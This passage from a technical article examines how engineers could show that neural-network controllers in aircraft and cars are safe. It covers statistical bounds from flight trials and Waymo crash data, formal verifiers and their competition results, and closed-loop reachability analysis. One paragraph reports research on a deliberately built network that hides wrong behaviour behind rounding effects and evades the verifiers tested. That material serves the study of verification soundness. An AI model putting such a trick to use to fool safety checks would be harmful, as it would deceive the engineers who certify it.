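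The flight trials were meant to improve handling, and one research aircraft flies too little to reveal rare failures. Even a thousand failure-free hours, a long campaign for a single aircraft, would support a failure-rate limit no tighter than 3 × 10^-3 per hour. Learning in flight weakens the evidence further, because the weights change and the hours therefore come from different versions of the network.

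The X-62A, a modified F-16, gave learned software much more authority. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learned agents fly it in mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16. According to Defense News (2024), the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between agents, and they never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the pilots could disengage the AI without relying on it.

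Twenty-one flights without a takeover give a 95 per cent upper limit on the takeover rate of about 13 per cent per flight. If the flights averaged two hours, the limit is about 7 × 10^-2 takeovers per hour, or 70 million times the aviation bound. The flights tested several agents, so no single agent has even that record. Takeovers are also an imperfect measure of catastrophic failures, because a cautious pilot may step in when the agent would have recovered, or may allow a command that would have been fatal closer to the ground.

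The Air Force historically prohibited machine learning in flight control because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, according to Edwards. In April 2024 an official on the programme told Breaking Defense (2024) that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. He was talking about control of the aircraft itself, where a failure can be catastrophic, and did not rule out approving a network for a less critical job on board.

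### The human driver as the standard

Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). At an average of 30 miles per hour, that distance takes 2.7 million hours, so the rate is about 4 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, nearly 400 times the aviation bound.

The one-in-a-billion bound is for the loss of a whole aircraft, while most fatal road crashes kill one person. Aviation's limit of 10^-7 per hour for "hazardous" conditions is a closer comparison, and human drivers have fatal crashes at about four times that rate.

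In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety (quoted in Zipper). The rule of three gives a similar range if the cars average 20 miles per hour in city traffic.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
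| No more deaths per mile than human drivers | 240 million |
| At most 10^-7 failures per hour (aviation's "hazardous" limit) | 600 million |
| At most 10^-9 failures per hour (aviation's "catastrophic" limit) | 60 billion |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 11 years to cover the first distance. Fleets are now far larger. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its Chinese rival Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo's total grew by about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 600 million miles in early 2028 and 60 billion after nearly three centuries.

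Those distances assume no failures. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. If both count, the distance needed to show that the cars match human drivers rises from 240 million miles to about 500 million, even if there are no more deaths.

Waymo's record of two deaths in 127 million miles works out to one per 64 million, against a human average of one per 80 million. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, made this calculation and told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than the human average, but two deaths are too few to establish that. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one death per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from four times as deadly as human drivers to one-sixth as deadly.

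The calculation also mixes units. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a count for one fleet includes every fatal crash involving any of its cars. Waymo illustrates the problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has one in 100. A fleet with the same crash rate as these drivers would look twice as dangerous if researchers compared its rate with one crash in 200 miles.

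Assigning blame for crashes is also difficult. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos would include him, but a safety engineer looking for failures of the driving system might not.

Waymo's cars were directly responsible for no deaths in their first 127 million miles, or about 6.4 million hours at 20 miles per hour. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10^-7 such deaths per hour. That limit is about 500 times the aviation bound and close to the death rate for human drivers, although the human rate counts deaths regardless of who was to blame.

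Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers will take around 2 billion miles.

### Injuries and lesser crashes

Injury crashes are common enough to compare now. Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, the company uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the areas where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It does not adjust the other two measures for underreporting.

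| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes observed, the true average over the same distance could be as high as 7.75 at 95 per cent confidence. At 20 miles per hour, that gives an upper limit of about 6 × 10^-7 serious crashes per hour, regardless of fault.

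The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that several companies filed between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 by Waymos in driverless operation.

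Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent above the human one. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Companies are not required to report mileage, and the others had not done so, which meant IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

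Critics doubt that the two groups of drivers face the same risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, and that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's own benchmark partly answers this objection by leaving out freeways, but it does not adjust for time of day.

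Empty cars also make the record look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Koopman would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis for this reason alone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars crash less, but it does not show how a future record of occupant deaths would compare with that of human drivers.

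Journalists at Understanding AI read the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user hit the Waymo from a different direction, and in two the Waymo touched nothing. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. The journalists concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, stopping where they should not have or staying put for too long.

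These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than human drivers do on similar streets. They are less direct evidence of how often a network makes dangerous decisions, because they reflect the whole service, including its sensors, conventional code, choice of routes and support staff.

### Updates, new conditions and rescuers

Waymo also accumulated its miles using many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be responsible. Waymo did not address that possibility directly, but said that it tests and reviews every major update.

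Suppose a company with Waymo's mileage released a major update every month. Each version would drive about 17 million miles, or 850,000 hours, before the next replaced it. Even a perfect record would then support a limit no lower than 3.5 × 10^-6 per hour, and no version would be in use long enough to establish that it was as safe as a human driver.

Waymo pools all its releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. The pooled record is good evidence about whether Waymo's way of building and checking software tends to produce safe releases. An assessor can use it as prior evidence for the next release, but Zhao and colleagues found that old miles lose most of their value as evidence unless the assessor is nearly certain that the new version is no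 worse. The makers of an aircraft network could avoid restarting the count by freezing its weights, but they would have to leave any known faults uncorrected.

Conditions change as a fleet expands. Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its data nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, where winters are snowy. It was also testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It plans to operate in London and Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Engineers also cannot easily predict which new situations will cause trouble. Liu estimates that about 95 per cent of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or disengage are routine for people.

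A large fleet can fail all at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. In Wuhan in April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The rule of three treats each hour as a separate trial, but a thousand cars in the same blackout test the software against only one blackout. If a city has such an event about once in five years, adding more cars to a fleet there won't make the fleet encounter it more often. A fleet of aircraft all running one network would have the same problem.

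Human help can hide software failures. Waymo's cars can contact a remote worker in confusing situations, and Cummings argues that safety claims mean little without details of this "human babysitting". Waymo responds that an independent audit found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The audit supports the safety of the arrangement as a whole, but the crash record cannot show how the software would have performed without help.

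Other drivers also prevent crashes when driverless cars make mistakes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles steered around it safely. A fifth collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. If the Waymo had moved off a little sooner, the error would not have appeared in the crash data. Similarly, a car that passes a stopped school bus is not counted in the crash data unless it hits someone.

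Stopping is usually a car's safest response to trouble, but it can be the wrong one. In 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. The robotaxi braked, then pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. In Arizona two years later, a Waymo robotaxi ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while the car was moving, and stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so road records give little indication of how often a neural network flying one would get into trouble that it had to fly out of.

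### Success rates for robots

Robot makers often report successes per task, such as the share of parts that a robot picks up and packs correctly. Converting such a figure into catastrophes per hour requires knowing how many tasks the robot attempts in an hour and what share of its failures are catastrophic. If a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour and fails at 4 per cent of them, it fails 2.4 times an hour. Most of those failures may be dropped parts, but to meet a bound of 10^-9 per hour, no more than one failure in 2.4 billion could be catastrophic. A trial that records only success or failure cannot be used to estimate that share.

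A higher success rate would not supply it either. A robot can also injure someone while completing its task, and the trial may still count as a success.

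## Proofs about the network alone

Testing and operating records show only how a network handled the inputs it received, whereas a proof can cover every input in a stated range. The simplest proofs treat the network as a function and leave out the vehicle. Engineers specify a set of inputs and the acceptable outputs for them, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network produces only acceptable outputs for those inputs.

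### A proof for two neurons

Consider a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

Its output is y = a + b. Engineers call the function max(0, ·) a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

A verifier might begin with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a violation. The upper limit of 2 is too loose because interval arithmetic ignores that a and b depend on the same input. The neuron a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1, so y never reaches 2.

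The verifier can finish the proof by splitting the problem according to the sign of x:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then a = x and b = 0, so y is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again between 0 and 1.

Every permitted input falls under one of these cases, and the output never exceeds 1 in either, so the property holds.

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of the number entering each neuron, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of signs, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300, can have up to about 2 × 10^90. A practical verifier has to deal with nearly all of these combinations without examining them one at a time.

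### Constraint solving

The first verifier to manage this on networks as large as those of ACAS Xu came from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Reluplex turns the problem round and searches for an input that violates the property. In the example, it would look for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

- x is between −1 and 1;
- y is at least 1.5;
- y = a + b;
- a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

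Without the last line, the constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves such problems quickly. Reluplex extends the simplex method by letting a neuron temporarily break its ReLU rule. It might start from x = 0, a = 1.5 and b = 0, which satisfies every linear constraint but gives the first neuron the wrong output. Raising x to 1.5 would repair the neuron but take x out of its range. Reluplex keeps making such repairs, and splits on a neuron's sign only after repairing that neuron five times. In this example both signs lead to a contradiction, so no input violates the property. If the search had found values that satisfied every constraint, they would have been a counterexample.

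During the search, Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often determines the signs of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons frequently determined the signs of all the others. They tested solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each problem. The best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

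The team then wrote ten properties that the 45 networks should have. Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The network's score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500 (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

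| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
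| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in a given region | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tried | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tried | 11 hours |

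Katz and colleagues judged the counterexamples to property 2 acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than the designers needed, and they learned this only because the verifier refuted it.

### Following whole sets of inputs

Other verifiers compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce. If the whole set is acceptable, the property holds. This approach, *abstract interpretation*, came from the analysis of conventional programs, and interval arithmetic is its simplest form. Interval arithmetic takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, but it discards information about how quantities are related, as it did with the two neurons.

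PyRAT, which Lemesle and colleagues developed at the French research agency CEA, can keep track of these relations using *zonotopes*. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's output always lies within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25, and the second's lies within 0.25 of −0.5x + 0.25. When PyRAT adds the two, the terms in x cancel. So y must lie within 0.5 of 0.5, or between 0 and 1, which proves the property without a split.

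DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, gives each neuron a straight line that its output never rises above and another that it never falls below. The upper lines in the example are

a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

Adding them gives y ≤ 1. In a deeper network, DeepPoly substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next until only the network's inputs remain. PyRAT also includes a version of this method and can combine it with the others.

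Methods of this kind are sound but incomplete. At x = 0 the upper line allows a to be as high as 0.5, although it is really 0, and this error builds up over many layers until the limits are too loose to prove anything. The usual remedy is *branch and bound*. The verifier computes limits for the whole problem and, if they are inconclusive, splits it in two by dividing the range of an input or fixing the sign of a neuron. It then computes tighter limits for each part and splits again where necessary. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Graphics processors suit this work because they can compute limits for many parts at once.

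### Why the worst case is so hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms a counterexample, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can take exponentially long.

The reason is that a ReLU network can represent any logical puzzle made of yes-or-no variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of competition problems that do this. Each input stands for one variable. Some neurons calculate whether the puzzle's conditions hold, and the rest detect any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

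The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, but a manufacturer needs a proof for only one network. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables each. The difficulty also depends on how engineers build the network. Researchers made the networks in another problem set harder to verify without changing their outputs. Manufacturers can instead use training methods that make verification easier. NP-completeness therefore supports the premise that proof is infeasible, but only for networks that nobody designed with verification in mind, and even among those there are many exceptions.

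### What verifiers can do now

The competition, VNN-COMP, had 13 entrants in 2026. Its main track contained 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits like those of DeepPoly with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Time allowed per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
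|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, the ten properties | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Estimators of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
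| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu problems, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve. They found that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not.

The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons can change sign within the region that the property covers. An ACAS Xu property may cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds, while the VGG-16 properties concern slight changes to a single picture. A proof about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, is therefore not evidence that verifiers could establish a broad safety property for a network of that size.

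The competition's short time limits keep it affordable, whereas a manufacturer could spend weeks on one network. But more time does not always help. When the organisers of one set of problems allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers, it failed to resolve 5 per cent of them.

Writing a verifier has become much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months. It came second, with 3,108 problems solved, and the organisers did not penalise any of its answers in the main track.

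They did penalise eight other tools, one of them 955 times, although a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns only 10. They penalised α,β-CROWN once. Ladner and colleagues do not separate penalties for false proofs from those for missing or invalid counterexamples. The difference matters greatly for safety, because a bad counterexample wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof could allow a dangerous network into service.

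Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet SobolBox earned full marks on two sets of problems. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the problem set's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

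### Small regions in a large input space

For image classifiers, most of these properties concern *local robustness*. The verifier proves that the network gives a particular picture the same label however its pixels change, as long as each changes by no more than a small amount ε. Such a proof covers infinitely many pictures, but they are nearly identical. With 28 by 28 pixels, brightness from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.1, the proof covers at most 0.2^784, or about 10^-548, of the input space.

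Most of that space is noise, so a fairer measure is how often the property holds for realistic pictures. The competition's hardest image problems came from networks trained to be robust. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent, a verifier could also prove that the label would survive any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Even if the verifier had succeeded on all 10,000 pictures, the rule of three would only limit its failure rate on new pictures to 3 in 10,000.

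Local robustness also concerns only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct. A network that labels an occupied runway as empty may keep giving that label under every small change to the image, and so count as robust.

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify over their whole input space. A verifier can divide the five-dimensional input space of an ACAS Xu network into boxes and check them all, provided that someone has specified the acceptable advisories for each box. The ten properties do not cover every box, because six of them apply to only one of the 45 networks and the others apply only to particular kinds of encounter. A set of networks could satisfy all ten and still turn the drone into an intruder in a situation that the properties do not cover. ACAS Xu's lookup tables offer a way to specify the acceptable advisories for the remaining situations.

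### No specification for pictures

Nobody has an equivalent of those tables for a camera. To verify that a network detects when "there is a pedestrian on the image", an example from Lemesle and colleagues, engineers would need an exact mathematical description of every picture that contains a pedestrian. If they could write that description, they would have little need for the network. Local robustness is popular partly because it uses labelled pictures instead of such a description.

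One way to cover more pictures is to describe how they arise. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs. Properties of this network can refer to physical quantities, such as the aircraft's position. Nine tools in VNN-COMP solved all 60 problems about it.

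The proofs hold for every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges. A real camera will also record glare, rain, worn paint and vehicles in places where the training data had none, and two numbers cannot represent all of that. The engineers would have to show that the generator can come close enough to every picture the camera might take, which is the original specification problem again.

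Geometry gives a more trustworthy description, but so far only for tiny camera movements. In another set of problems, researchers used a detailed three-dimensional model of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as a camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of the 100, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

For image-based control, the lack of a specification is therefore a greater obstacle than computing time. A faster verifier would prove more local properties, but those proofs would still not show whether the network recognises a runway or a pedestrian in a picture unlike those in the test set.

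### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

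Rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has certified. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this with two image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify it as robust, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to switching labels. They then altered the pixels at random by up to two ten-millionths until the running program did switch. They tried 32 pictures on each classifier, with five standard ways of doing the same calculation, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded on 25 of the 32 colour pictures when they used the fastest method, which has larger rounding errors.

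Jia and Rinard deliberately chose pictures at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to matter when the proof leaves a wide margin. But Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly stricter property and assuming that the difference covers the error, because some networks magnify tiny errors enormously.

A malicious developer could build such a network deliberately. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, gave a digit classifier extra neurons that compute sums like the ones above. The result depends on the number format or on the order in which the computer adds, and it switches the rest of the network between normal and wrong behaviour. One of their networks labelled 98 per cent of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, but only 0.1 per cent when it handled them one at a time.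 They tested ten verifier configurations, including DeepPoly and a relative of α,β-CROWN. All ten missed both the wrong behaviour that depended on the number format and the hardest version that depended on the order of addition, although none of the tested computers triggered that version.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range it computes always contains the exact answer. This prevents the verifier's rounding from invalidating the proof about the ideal network, but the program in the aircraft may still give a different answer from that network.

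The gap is easier to close in an aircraft than in a data centre, because aircraft engineers can fix the processor, the number format and the order of every operation. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives reliable limits if it follows that order and allows for the same rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that the computer can remove any rounding error. In either case the proof applies to one implementation, and the engineers would have to check it again after changing the processor or the compiler.

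### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program and may contain mistakes. Reluplex, for example, uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It periodically measures the accumulated error and recalculates if it exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Engineers need not trust the verifier if it also produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network, the proof would derive a contradiction for each sign of x. If x is positive, then y = x and x ≤ 1, so y cannot be 1.5 or more. The negative case is similar. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, a contradiction of this kind can always be derived by multiplying some of the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up. Finding the numbers may take hours, but a checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions.

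Proofs for real networks are longer. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for property 1, so a proof might have tens of thousands of cases, which is still little work for a checker. Ladner and colleagues write that research on such proofs is growing, and they hope the competition will eventually require a proof whenever a tool returns the result that a property holds.

A checked proof would provide the separate evidence that Rushby and colleagues' argument about fault-free software requires for the one-in-a-billion bound. The remaining doubt is whether the proof is correct. Even if all 1,982 of α,β-CROWN's competition proofs were correct, that record alone would support only an upper limit of about one false proof in 660, by the rule of three. A short checker that engineers can inspect line by line would justify much more confidence. It would not detect a property that was wrong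 or too narrow, and its result would apply to the aircraft's computer only if the constraints included that computer's rounding.

### Industrial trials

Aerospace companies have tried these methods mostly on networks that do not control anything. In ForMuLA, a joint project that reported in April 2023, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support learning assurance. Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with three networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining useful life from several hundred sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to decide when to replace parts, and pilots could see them in flight.

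Collins proposed three kinds of property. The estimate should change little when a few readings are off by 5 to 40 per cent, move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, and lie in an expected range when the readings lie in certain ranges. In 2026 seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving 45 of the properties and refuting 17. They can therefore handle networks and properties that an aircraft supplier considers realistic. The first two kinds of property are local, though, because Collins defined them around points picked at random from its test data.

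Airbus has studied *surrogate models*, networks that quickly approximate a slow engineering calculation. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a prototype that predicts the stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, to help tailor maintenance to each aircraft. It has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers. The team wanted to know whether the predicted stresses stay within set limits when the loads vary by up to 5 per cent, and checked this around 1,000 test points in three steps:

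1. A fast search looks for a violation by following the network's gradients, the directions in which its outputs change most quickly.
2. Where the search finds nothing, linear limits like those of DeepPoly try to prove that no violation exists.
3. An exact but slow solver settles the cases that remain.

About 45 per cent of the points failed. The fast search had already found all these violations, and few points were left for the exact solver. Proofs were needed to show that the other points had no violations, because a search cannot rule them out. Airbus then retrained the network with extra examples and with a method that penalises loose limits during training. For the five most troublesome outputs, the second method cut the rate of successful attacks by 5 to 10 per cent compared with earlier models.

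CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is closer to using neural networks for control. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists projects that use them to regulate cooling towers, steer particle beams and align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider. In the cooling-tower project, engineers wanted to confirm that the network could command fan speeds in a certain range. They gave a verifier the opposite claim, that no input leads to a speed in that range, so any counterexample would be an input that does.

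Fink and colleagues found that writing the properties to be proved is much of the difficulty. Safety engineers describe hazards, control engineers think in terms of stability and convergence, and verification specialists need exact logical formulas for their tools. The three groups often misunderstand one another and have to revise a specification several times. The current safety standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks in safety functions.

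Some requirements cannot be stated for the network alone. One of Fink and colleagues' examples is "The temperature must never go above 60 °C". A verifier can prove that the network commands full cooling whenever the sensor reads 55 °C, but the temperature may still exceed 60 °C, depending on how quickly the plant heats up, how strongly the fans cool it, and what the network commands at every later step.

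## Proofs about the network and the vehicle together

Each command changes the vehicle's state, and the new state is the network's next input. ACAS Xu repeats this cycle about sixty times in a one-minute encounter, and the flight can end in a collision even if every advisory looks acceptable by itself. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns every second would satisfy this property, but the drone would fly almost straight into the intruder.

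A steady turn would not help either. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that property 3 applies only when a head-on collision is less than a second away. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by less than 30 feet. ACAS Xu researchers count two aircraft at the same altitude as colliding if they come within 500 feet, and no advisory can keep them that far apart once the property applies.

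### Following a set of states through time

To prove a whole flight safe, researchers use reachability analysis, which tracks a set that is certain to contain every state the vehicle could be in. Each control period takes three steps:

1. From the current set of states, compute a set that contains every command the network could give.
2. From the states and the commands, use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state during the period and at its end.
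3. If that set includes a collision, stop without a proof. Otherwise, repeat from the states at the end of the period.

Suppose a vehicle starts between 8 and 12 metres from a wall and drives towards it. Once a second, a network reads the distance d in metres and commands a speed of d/2 metres per second, which takes effect at once. After one second the distance is d − d/2, half what it was, so the vehicle never reaches the wall. Interval arithmetic gives a different result.

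| Time | True range of distances | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m |
| 1 second | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 8 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 to 3 m | −2 to 7 m |

In the first second the speed lies between 4 and 6 metres per second. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance, although the vehicle travels at 6 metres per second only when it is 12 metres away. This error carries over into the next step. The computed range of distances grows by half every second, while the true range halves. After two seconds the computed range includes a crash that cannot happen.

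Splitting the starting range into four one-metre pieces is enough to prove the first two seconds safe, but not the third. Each further second requires pieces a third as wide, so a ten-second proof needs nearly 15,000 of them. Tracking how speed depends on distance, as zonotopes do, works better. If the distance is 10 + 2e, with e between −1 and 1, the speed is 5 + e and the next distance is also 5 + e, which gives the exact range of 4 to 6 metres. Real networks and curved flight paths do not allow exact relations, so some error remains and builds up.

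In ACAS Xu, the analysis must also follow both advisories when a set of states straddles the boundary between them. The system issues one of five advisories each second, so 20 seconds could produce 5^20 branches, or about 95 trillion.

### Forwards from the start of an encounter

Clavière and colleagues analysed ACAS Xu in this way in 2020. They placed both aircraft at the same altitude, which uses only five of the 45 networks, and fixed the drone's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600. The intruder flew straight and came into view at 8,000 feet, and they followed each encounter for up to 20 seconds. They divided the possible first positions into 80-foot arcs and the headings into narrow slices, which gave 198,764 starting cells.

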